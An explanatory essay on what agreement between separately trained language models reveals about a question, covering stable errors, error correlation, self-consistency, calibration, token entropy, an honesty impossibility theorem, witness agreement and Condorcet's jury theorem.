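# What agreement between independently trained AI models reveals about a question

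## The argument and the terms it needs

Cross-model agreement is the degree to which separately trained AI models, given the same question, return answers with the same meaning. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and mostly to guess which answers are wrong when nobody has an answer key. Comparing answers from several models may also reveal things about the question itself that no single model's answer could, such as how hard it is, whether its wording allows two readings, and whether the written record settles it.

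A *query* is a question in a fixed wording, such as "What is GOLD classification based on?" GOLD is a scheme for grading chronic obstructive lung disease, and the expected answer is the volume of air a patient can force out in one second, as a percentage of the normal value. If four models from four companies each answer this query without seeing what the others wrote, they form a *panel*.

If all four models give the same answer, that suggests the fact is well documented and the answer right, but they would also agree if they had all learned the same mistake. If all four differ and the query has one correct answer, we know without looking anything up that at least three are wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which ones are wrong, or whether the cause is missing knowledge or a loosely worded query. When asked ten times, each model may also repeat its own answer every time while contradicting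 the other three. Someone who consulted only one of them would see only consistent answers. Kimia Hamidieh, a researcher at MIT, says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the same answer over and over from ChatGPT is not necessarily correct, and that a different answer from Claude or Gemini gives some sense of how much to doubt it.

The 2026 preprint *Epistemic Field Theory* records what four real models did with the GOLD query. All of them gave answers related to lung disease, all were wrong, and they were wrong in different ways. Asked for the antidote to acetaminophen overdose, the same four correctly named N-acetylcysteine. Asked "What is APA?", in a set of legal questions, all four answered American Psychological Association, where the key had Administrative Procedure Act. Without the key, the acetaminophen result and the APA result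 look identical. (It is debatable whether the APA answers are even errors. Nothing in the three words of the query points to law.)

### What separately trained models have in common

A language model is a large network of numerical weights that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set those weights in stages. They first collect and clean examples from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This produces a base model with a broad range of information. In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and rewarding outputs that meet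 a checkable standard, as in mathematics and code. When the finished model answers a query, software draws from its probabilities, usually with some randomness, so the same query can produce different answers.

A "different training background" can therefore mean different data, a different developer, a different architecture (the layout of the network), or only different post-training on the same base model. Models can differ in one of these respects and share others. Two chatbots built on the same base model share nearly all their training text. Two from rival companies may also share much of it, since both companies drew on the public web, and most leading models use the same basic architecture, the transformer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a comparison of forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists these overlaps as possible reasons for the similarity it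 found, and adds that tuning on human feedback may push models towards similar habits. Errors can also pass between models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these links exist, because developers disclose little about how they build their most advanced models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the firm Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

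Models from different developers still differ in some ways. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) built their panel from five mid-sized open models by different vendors. They expected the models to have similar architectures and overlapping data, but counted on differences in data pipelines, random starting weights and post-training to produce different answers. In this literature, "independent" can mean that different organisations trained the models, or it can mean, in the statistical sense, that one model's failure doesn't change the probability of another's. Models can be independent in the first sense without being independent in the second.

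### Answers, models and queries

Correctness is a property of a single answer, while accuracy and calibration are properties of a model on a set of queries. Accuracy is the share of queries the model answers correctly, and calibration is how closely its confidence matches its success rate. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of every 100 are right. Because calibration is an average over many queries, a model with excellent calibration can still be confidently wrong on a particular one.

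Difficulty, ambiguity and whether the record settles the query are properties of the query, but in the sense used here, such properties are always relative to some population of models. *Epistemic Field Theory* calls its agreement score "a property of the query itself", then describes it better as how the query interacts with the models' collective knowledge. The GOLD query might become easy if four stronger models replaced the panel, even with the same wording, much as an exam question can be hard for one class and easy for another. Even ambiguity, which sounds more objective, affects a panel only through the interpretations its models learned in training.

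Self-consistency also differs from cross-model agreement. *Self-consistency* measures how much repeated samples from one model agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) defines it as the share of samples that match the most common answer, so 45 matching samples out of 50 give 0.9. The term also names the procedure of returning that answer. *Cross-model agreement* measures how much the models in a panel agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses its simplest form, the share of models that give the most common answer, so three matching models out of four give 0.75.

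### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. One model's error can be stable. Resampling brings back the same wrong answer, which then looks like knowledge.
2. Separately trained models err differently.
3. So their wrong answers scatter, while their right answers coincide.
4. So agreement varies from query to query in an informative way, high where the models have settled on the truth and low where the query is hard, ambiguous or unsettled.
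5. This variation is invisible from inside any one model.

*Epistemic Field Theory* puts the conclusion at its most confident: consensus captures "query-level epistemic properties that single-model methods cannot access".

Hardly anyone disputes that models' errors are stable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected false answers that post-trained models had given with at least 95% probability, and drew ten fresh samples for each. The model repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases.

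The most disputed premise is the second, that separately trained models err differently. It is difficult partly because it contains two claims. Models may fail on different queries, or they may fail on the same query but give different wrong answers. Liu measures these separately, with one number for how much failures coincide and another for how often a model that errs gives the wrong answer the others tend to give.

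*Error correlation* measures how far failures coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula. If two models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would fail on 100 and 50 of 1,000 queries. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on 5 queries on average. The largest possible overlap is 50, which happens when the better model fails only where the worse one does. An overlap of 25 would give a correlation between their failures of ρ ≈ 0.31. The error rates are the same in all three cases, so we can infer little from two models' accuracy about how often they fail together.

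A positive error correlation does not by itself refute the argument, though people sometimes cite it as a refutation. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 queries are hard, and two models each have an independent 50% chance of failing on each hard query and never fail on the rest. On average, each model fails 100 times and both fail on the same query 50 times, where independence across the whole set would give 10. The correlation is 0.44. But for any given query, one model's failure carries no information about the other's, a property called *conditional independence*. The whole correlation comes from some queries being harder than others, which is the kind of variation the fourth premise is meant to let us infer.

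Shared wrong answers do more damage because the models then agree on something false. Kim and colleagues looked at pairs of models on four-option questions that both had answered incorrectly. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time, but the models matched about 60% of the time. More accurate pairs matched more often, even after the analysis accounted for a common developer. Some of this matching may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead even models trained on different data. Whatever the cause, shared errors give a wrong answer more votes in a panel of models.

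Using different models still reduces the overlap in errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave small models rough numerical estimation problems and compared the errors of single draws. In its main results, errors correlated at 0.906 when both draws came from the same model and at 0.591 when they came from different models. This supports a weaker form of the premise, that errors differ more between separately trained models than between repeated draws from one model. It does not support the independence of errors that the simple argument needs, and *Epistemic Field Theory* acknowledges that its own data violate that assumption.

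The scattering in the third premise also requires more than one possible wrong answer. A yes-or-no query has only one, so two models that both get it wrong must agree. A query whose answer is a number or a name usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so scattering is at least possible.

Even where wrong answers do scatter, the level of agreement still has to be interpreted. Hamidieh and colleagues trace disagreement to two different situations: hard questions to which the models lack the answer, and open questions with many correct responses, such as a request to summarise an article. High agreement is just as ambiguous. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty labs to choose one answer where a great many were equally valid, and in one case "oak" made up 95% of all the answers. That agreement revealed a habit the models share, not a fact about the world.

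### What one model can and cannot reveal

Testing the fifth premise requires a way to compare warning signals. The usual measure is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. If a score gives two wrong answers risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers risks of 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher risk in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so a score can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

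Gorbett and Jana (2026) argue in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that a model's own uncertainty cannot reveal confident errors, because a confident model shows little uncertainty whether or not it is right. In their example, one model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model, reading that answer, assigns "1942" a low probability, which signals a possible error. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this signal from the second model reached a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

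That shows an advantage, which is a weaker claim than "cannot access". Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to state their confidence in each answer to 100 trivia questions, and the stated numbers reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. The test was small, with nine errors from one model and eight from the other. The result also does not hold everywhere. In the data of *Epistemic Field Theory*, self-reported confidence did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.461, while cross-model consensus reached 0.787. But the trivia result is still a counterexample to "cannot access", and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

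The same trivia experiment suggests that the premise holds better for repeated sampling than for stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues also compared each answer with three further samples from the same model, and this did much worse than asking the model for its confidence, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Repeated sampling can only show what a model already tends to produce, while a stated confidence may also draw on, for instance, what the model learned in training about which kinds of question tend to go wrong. The fifth premise is therefore defensible only in a narrower form than the published one, namely that one model's samples do not contain the answers other models would give, and that a model asked how sure it is can at best estimate how those answers would compare.

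## Why a model's own confidence is not enough

### Why resampling repeats an error

When a model answers one question ten times, all ten answers come from the same probability distribution. Suppose the question is who wrote a little-known novel, and the model puts 90% of its probability on the wrong author. On average, nine of the ten samples will name that author. Another model that puts 90% on the right author will repeat its answer just as often. Taking a thousand samples would give a more precise estimate of the 90%, but it wouldn't show which model is right.

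*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers this simple account explains. It used data that Ding had published on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and its smaller versions. Each run consists of 50 samples on one question. Zhang and colleagues used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model chose each answer, then simulated 50 independent draws with those frequencies. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in runs where the most common answer was wrong. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it reproduced 59–78%. In five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), it reproduced nearly all of it. So a stable preference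 for a wrong answer is enough to explain most agreement on wrong answers. The simulation can't show where the preference comes from, which could be the training data or a badly written question.

Post-training seems to create many of these preferences. Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to five small open base models and their post-trained versions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model gave its tokens (words or pieces of words) an average probability of at least 95%. The base version of Mistral-7B made 97 confident errors and the post-trained version made 1,366. Huang and colleagues trace part of the rise to a common method called direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The training objective always favours a wider gap between their probabilities, however wide it already is. The gap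 can therefore grow even when the model has learned nothing about the fact in question, leaving it confident in an answer it has no basis for.

In ten fresh samples at a common randomness setting, Mistral-7B repeated the same false name for 68.4% of its confident errors, and Qwen3-8B did so for 72.3%. Raising the randomness to the highest setting in the main comparison reduced Mistral's share to 44.1%, but the right answer appeared in only 12.4% of samples.

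Self-consistency detected these errors barely better than chance. On 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers from each model, its AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. This was a narrow and difficult test because every answer had a probability of 95% or more, which meant repeated samples were bound to agree on nearly all of them, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who did not restrict their data in this way, got AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85. Resampling therefore provides some information about ordinary errors but almost none about the confident errors described in the first premise.

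### The most consistent model was not the most accurate

Ding's study used standard benchmark questions rather than a test built to contain confident errors. In it, 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course put overlapping sets of GPQA and AIME questions to the GPT-4.1 family. Each participant wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question, for 265,000 samples in all. Agreement among the samples correlated with correctness in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly).

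The full-size GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model. Its self-consistency reached 0.8 or more on 77% of its GPQA entries, where an entry is one runner's 50 samples on one question. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.8 in 62% of entries, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. The full-size model also had lower majority accuracy on these questions, at 48% against 52% for mini, so choosing between the two by self-consistency would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

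These models are old now, and Ding's main study included no models with reasoning training. He also ran a small check on newer models from Anthropic, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had self-consistency of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions and was slightly more accurate overall. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the ordering is the same as in the GPT-4.1 family.

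A model can return the same letter 50 times partly because of where that letter sits in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's majority choice remained the same answer on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever answer was listed there.

Someone with a single model can change the prompt as well as resample, which weakens the premise that one model can't expose its own errors. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that inconsistency across prompts exceeded 50% on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. An answer that stays the same under resampling may therefore change when the prompt is reworded. They also found that common techniques for detecting false outputs detect consistency rather than correctness, so they would still miss an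 error that survives rewording. Ding's data contain many such errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried the question, even though the runners had written different prompts.

A second model can help with errors that a model repeats across samples, if it doesn't share them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This figure leaves out questions on which Llama made that error only some of the time, so it understates how often the two models would give the same wrong answer if each were sampled once.

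### Asking a model whether it can answer

Instead of resampling, a user can ask the model whether it is able to answer. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested how much of the information in such self-assessments is specific to the model giving them. They put questions from six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, to 20 models ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before answering each question, the model said yes or no to whether it could answer. Moran and Whiting then compared these judgements across models and with the models' actual performance.

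Moran and Whiting treat each yes or no as the result of a hidden score falling above or below a cut-off. Two models may rank a set of questions by difficulty in the same order, while one says yes to 80% of them and the other to 40%. They will then disagree often, but each time the first model will say yes and the second no. The models came close to this pattern on the factual benchmarks. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test that Moran and Whiting turned into a general-knowledge test by removing the passages, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and on LegalBench. It broke down on mathematics and code, where the statistical model did not fit the data.

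If a model could judge its own abilities, it should tend to do better than another model on questions where it predicted it could answer and the other predicted it could not. This relation was tiny, at 0.037 on SQuAD, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Among models of similar accuracy, it disappeared on every dataset except MATH, a set of mathematics problems. There, models trained to reason often solved the problem when they were supposed to judge only whether they could, so their confidence was useful because they had attempted the question. On the other datasets, Claude's judgement of whether it could answer predicted Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

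Moran and Whiting then compared several ways of predicting whether a given model would be right. To measure the model's own confidence, they asked it the yes-or-no question 20 times and took the share of yeses. To measure the panel's confidence, they averaged one yes or no from every model. They also trained simple classifiers, one on surface features of the question, such as its length and reading level, and another on those features plus the model's written reasoning about its confidence. The AUROCs were as follows.

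| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | Panel's average confidence | Question text | Question and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
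| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |

The panel's average beat the model's own confidence in six of the seven rows, and the two were level on MMLU-Pro. Both scores average about 20 yes-or-no judgements, so the panel's advantage doesn't come from having more of them. One model asked 20 times mostly gives the same judgement because its cut-off stays the same, whereas 20 models with different cut-offs produce a graded score. A question that gets a yes from every model is rated easier than one that gets a yes only from the models with the most lenient cut-offs.

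Moran and Whiting pooled the models' confidence and never compared their answers, so the table doesn't show that cross-model agreement works. Twenty models could all be confident and give 20 different answers, and the question would still score as safe. The result also weakens part of the argument for panels, which is that a single model can't detect how hard a question is. If models agree on which questions are hard, each of them has some information about difficulty.

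That shared sense is not very good, though. Across all the SQuAD questions, the shared confidence factor correlated at 0.591 with the matching factor for performance. On the contested questions, where the models differed in both confidence and success, the correlation fell to 0.230. Much of what the models had in common was the ability to recognise questions that nearly all of them would get right or nearly all would get wrong. Each row of the table also comes from a single model, so the panel's advantage could easily be larger or smaller for others.

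### A theorem about honesty, and whether it favours panels

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond poor self-assessment. It proves that a model whose response depends only on the query can't always be honest about what it doesn't know. Its example is the query "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model would state the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. But the query is the same in both cases, so it gives the model no way to tell which response is honest.

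Let π(r | q) be the probability that the model gives response r to query q. We call the model honest, with a margin of error ε, if for every query it has probability at least 1 − ε of giving the correct answer when there is one, and of abstaining when there isn't.

1. The model receives only q, which is the same in both worlds, so its response probabilities are the same in both.
2. Honesty in world A requires π(correct answer | q) ≥ 1 − ε.
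3. Honesty in world B requires π(abstain | q) ≥ 1 − ε.
4. Answering and abstaining exclude each other, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. But steps 2 and 3 make them add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5.

With a margin of 10%, for instance, the model would have to answer 90% of the time and also abstain 90% of the time, which is impossible.

A panel of models can't tell the two worlds apart either. Suppose four models answer the query separately, and the panel reports an answer if at least three of them give it and otherwise abstains. Each model's probabilities depend only on the query q, so the probability of each combination of answers, and therefore of each final output, also depends only on q. The same four steps then apply to the panel. If it abstains 90% of the time in world B, it also abstains 90% of the time in world A, where it should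 have answered.

So the theorem gives no reason to prefer a panel to a single model, but it does show where an advantage would have to come from. The proof holds the model fixed while the world changes, but a real model's weights depend on its training text, which depends on the world. If the Yamamoto study exists and reached the training data, the model has different weights from those it would have had in a world without the study. Each version of the model could be honest in its own world. The impossibility applies only where the model would have had the same weights in both worlds, for example because the study is too obscure for the training data to mention it.

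A panel can do better than the first model in such a case only if at least one other member learned from evidence that does differ between the worlds. A model trained on an archive of medical journals might have seen the study, or enough of the field to decline to answer. The panel then helps because its members learned from different evidence. A developer could get much the same benefit by adding the archive to the first model's training data, or by letting that model search the archive before answering.

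A panel can also help in a way the theorem doesn't rule out. Suppose all four members learned from much the same text. If that text included the study, all four would report its conclusion. If it didn't, each might invent a different conclusion, because the models started from different random weights or went through different post-training. Their disagreement would then reveal that the study was missing, which a single model repeating its own invention would hide. This doesn't conflict with the proof, because the models' weights differ between the two cases. But the method works only if the invented conclusions do differ, which the theorem can't establish.

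Mason and Anand also prove a result about training. Suppose a supervisor rewards a model's responses but can do only a limited amount of checking, and checking a plausible invention would take more than that. The supervisor then sees the same thing whether the response is true or false, gives the same reward, and so can't train the model to answer in one case and abstain in the other. Adding judges who see only what earlier judges pass on doesn't help, because no judge in the chain learns anything new about the world. The members of a panel answer the query afresh instead of grading one another's text, so they don't form such a chain. But a panel still doesn't check answers against the world, and three invented answers that happen to match could mislead the supervisor more than one would.

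### Why ordinary training does not separate ignorance from chance

A model may be unsure because it lacks a fact or because the question has many acceptable answers, and the probability it gives an answer doesn't by itself show which. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to say something about digit 5641 of π. A model might give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because many other replies would be fine, including a remark that the digit is odd.

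They use coins to show why ordinary training doesn't teach the difference. Suppose a model is trained on pictures of coins to predict how each will land. In one collection, every coin is fair. In another, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, but the pictures don't show which are which. The best prediction for both collections is 50% heads, and a model that makes it is perfectly calibrated. If the training data contain only one flip per coin, both collections give heads half the time with no visible pattern, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. There is nothing more to learn about how the fair coins will land, while the model could in principle learn how each coin in the second collection lands, but its training can't reveal which case applies.

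Two flips of each coin do separate the collections. With fair coins, the two flips match half the time. With the one-sided coins, they always match. Johnson and colleagues therefore train a model to predict pairs of outcomes and let it look at the first before predicting the second, which they call cheating. They measure what it gains by

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y again, having seen y) − p(y)].

For heads with fair coins, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, because seeing the first flip doesn't help the model predict the second. With the one-sided coins, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The paper's title refers to the idea that an expert doesn't need to look at someone else's answer. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs also correctly estimates how far the true probabilities vary around its own prediction.

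A weaker test can miss whether a model's reported uncertainty is meaningful. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) examines models that output a spread of possible probabilities. It calls such a model epistemically calibrated if, for each spread the model reports, the event happens as often as the spread's average predicts. Suppose a set of coins lands heads half the time overall, and a model labels a random half of them "certainly 50%" and the rest "anywhere from 0 to 100%". The model would pass, because both labels average 50% and each group would still land heads half the time.

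This result may not fully carry over to language models, because their training text isn't strictly limited to one outcome per input. A forum thread in which several people answer the same question is a rough version of paired data, although people who reply have usually read the earlier replies. For a factual question with one right answer, chance plays little part, so low confidence mostly does mean ignorance. The result therefore matters most for open or ambiguous queries. It shows that good training doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, though some models may have partly learned to.

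Johnson and colleagues' study doesn't support panels in general either, since models can agree because they share a limitation. The study also tested an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data from different starting points. The true pattern contained rapid changes that the models failed to fit. With plenty of data, they converged on the same wrong answer and reported low uncertainty.

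### Signals inside the model

The strongest evidence against "cannot access" comes from the probabilities a model computes as it writes. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and *entropy* measures how spread out they are. A 90/10 split between two tokens gives an entropy of 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Low entropy means high confidence, with nearly all the probability on one token. Computing entropy requires only one answer from one model.

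Mason and Anand tested token entropy on 200 queries, half of them answerable and half about invented people, fictional diseases, future events and the like. Across four small open models, it separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.757. The models also largely agreed about which queries had high entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.762. Mason and Anand take this as a sign that entropy reflects the query more than the particular model. If they are right, a single model's entropy does reveal a property of the query. The agreement was weaker, at 0.36, among a more varied set of models for which they could see only the five most likely tokens at each step.

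Entropy detects some of the confident errors that resampling misses. In the test by Huang and colleagues where self-consistency was close to guessing, entropy at the model's final layer scored 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. The models had put at least 95% of their probability on the tokens they chose, but the spread of the remainder still gave some information about whether the answer was correct. The practical gain was small. Discarding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

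They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a Mistral model, using 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident errors. After ten rounds of preference training had made the model more overconfident, a classifier reading one of the last layers still reached an AUROC of 0.804. So the model's activations differed between right and wrong answers even when its stated probabilities hardly did. However, the classifier needed thousands of labelled examples to find this difference, which did not show in the model's answers.

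Moran and Whiting's table contains a milder version of the same result. On three of the six benchmarks, a classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the model's reasoning was better at predicting the model's success than the model's own yes-or-no verdict. On LegalBench, the AUROC rose from 0.474 to 0.788. The reasoning contained signs of likely failure that the verdict didn't reflect. Surface features of the question alone, such as length and reading level, reached 0.662 on LegalBench, ahead of both the model's own confidence and the panel's average confidence. Some of what makes a question hard can therefore be detected from its wording, without a panel.

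Other researchers try to get the model to use such information itself. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews work that trains models to predict whether they can answer a question, or to output an "I don't know" token, and proposes a way to find the limits of a model's knowledge without further training. In that paper, "query-level" refers to whether one particular model can answer the query, which is narrower than the query's difficulty for a population of models. Moran and Whiting also cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2025), in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but it may not help identify wrong answers, because a model can correctly predict that it will answer "1942" without detecting that 1942 is wrong.

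How well a model's stated confidence predicts whether it is right depends heavily on the questions. In the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, described in the previous section, stated confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. On the queries that Mason and Anand used, which included plausible fabrications, the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 across four model families. A user who doesn't already know what kind of query they are dealing with can't tell whether high confidence suggests a right or a wrong answer, so they don't know when to reverse the score.

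"Cannot observe" is therefore too strong. One model can carry a good deal of information about whether a query is hard for it, and probably about whether the query is hard for models in general. But the evidence suggests that a model does not reliably report this information, and that resampling it doesn't recover what it leaves out. The difference matters in practice because users often lack the access needed to read entropy or activations. Mason and Anand note that early commercial models exposed their token probabilities but many recent ones don't, while anyone can put the same query to a second company's model.

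Internal signals can also be misleading. Mason and Anand found that their models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones, since a plausible author and year are easy to generate while the details of an actual paper are not. A detector that treats high entropy as a sign of error would flag the real reference and let the invented one through. A second model might give a different reference or answer that it knows of none, which would provide a warning that the first model's probabilities do not.

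## Why agreement between independent sources counts as evidence

### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Much of the theory of agreement comes from philosophers thinking about witnesses. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having conferred. One such report may do little to support the story, but several can make it very probable, because witnesses who could have told many different false stories are unlikely to tell the same one by accident.

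An example from *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* makes the effect easy to calculate. A crime has ten suspects, each with a 10% chance of being the culprit, and two witnesses both name a suspect called Smith. Each witness names the true culprit 60% of the time and, when mistaken, is equally likely to name any of the other nine. The witnesses are independent, meaning that once we fix who did it, one witness's answer doesn't change the probability of the other's.

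1. The chance that both witnesses are right is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
2. The chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
3. Two mistaken witnesses name the same person one time in nine, so the chance that they agree on a wrong name is 0.16/9 ≈ 0.018.
4. When the witnesses agree, they are therefore right with a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.018) ≈ 95%.

If there were only two suspects, mistaken witnesses would always name the same person. The figure in step 3 would be 0.16, and the result would fall to 0.36/0.52 ≈ 69%. The witnesses are as accurate and as independent as before. The only change is in how often two wrong answers match. If we write c for that chance, the general formula is

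P(right, given agreement) = P(both right) / [P(both right) + c × P(both wrong)].

The formula separates how often two sources are both wrong from how often their wrong answers then match. The table below varies these one at a time for two sources that are each right 60% of the time. The middle row uses a match rate of about 60%, which is how often Kim and colleagues found that two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

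| Chance that two wrong answers match | Right when they agree, if failures are independent | Right when they agree, if both always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 95% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 71% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% |

Agreement is strong evidence when wrong answers scatter, even if the two sources fail on exactly the same questions. If wrong answers always match, agreement raises the probability that the shared answer is correct only from 60% to 69%, even when the sources fail independently. The chance that two wrong answers match, c, therefore matters more here than error correlation, although researchers often report only the correlation.

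The same calculation works for witnesses who are usually wrong. With ten suspects and witnesses who are right 40% of the time, an answer that two witnesses agree on is 80% likely to be correct. But witnesses who are right 10% of the time do no better than picking names at random, so the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10% however many of them name him. Lewis accepted this limit and held that agreement adds nothing unless each report has some credibility of its own. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, call this his negative thesis and find it essentially correct. Lewis also needed agreement to make a conclusion probable enough to rely on. Olsson and Shogenji conclude that this stronger claim depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. The example follows this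 rule by giving each of the ten suspects an equal chance of being guilty. If an alibi had left Smith with a 1% chance at the start, two witnesses who are right 60% of the time would raise it only to 65% by naming him.

The value of c can also depend on which answer the witnesses give. Suppose one suspect is notorious, and half of all mistaken witnesses name him when he is innocent. If two witnesses agree on him, there is only a 50% chance that he is the culprit. If they agree on one of the other suspects, there is about a 98% chance that they are right, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely both name that person. Likewise, a panel's agreement on an obvious answer may be much weaker evidence than its agreement on an unusual one.

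Philosophers usually discuss this under the name of coherence, which covers more than two sources giving the same answer. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* starts from the intuition that the more coherent a story is, the more confident we may be in it, other things being equal. Coherence in this wider sense is hard to define. In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann (2005) point out that "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The addition makes the story more coherent but can't make it more probable. Bovens and Hartmann, and Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. Most of these difficulties don't arise when two sources give the same short answer, but the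 result still depends on the starting probabilities, the sources' reliability and the value of c.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result about larger groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem rests on two assumptions:

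- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than 1/2.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, it is 65% for three voters, 75% for eleven and about 98% for 101. Each vote is like a toss of a coin biased towards the truth, so with enough voters the share of correct votes settles near 60%, which is more than half.

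Condorcet also had a formula for a vote that has already taken place, which is closer to the position of someone reading a panel's answers. If h voters chose one alternative and k chose the other, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the majority is right with probability

pᵐ / [pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ], where m = h − k.

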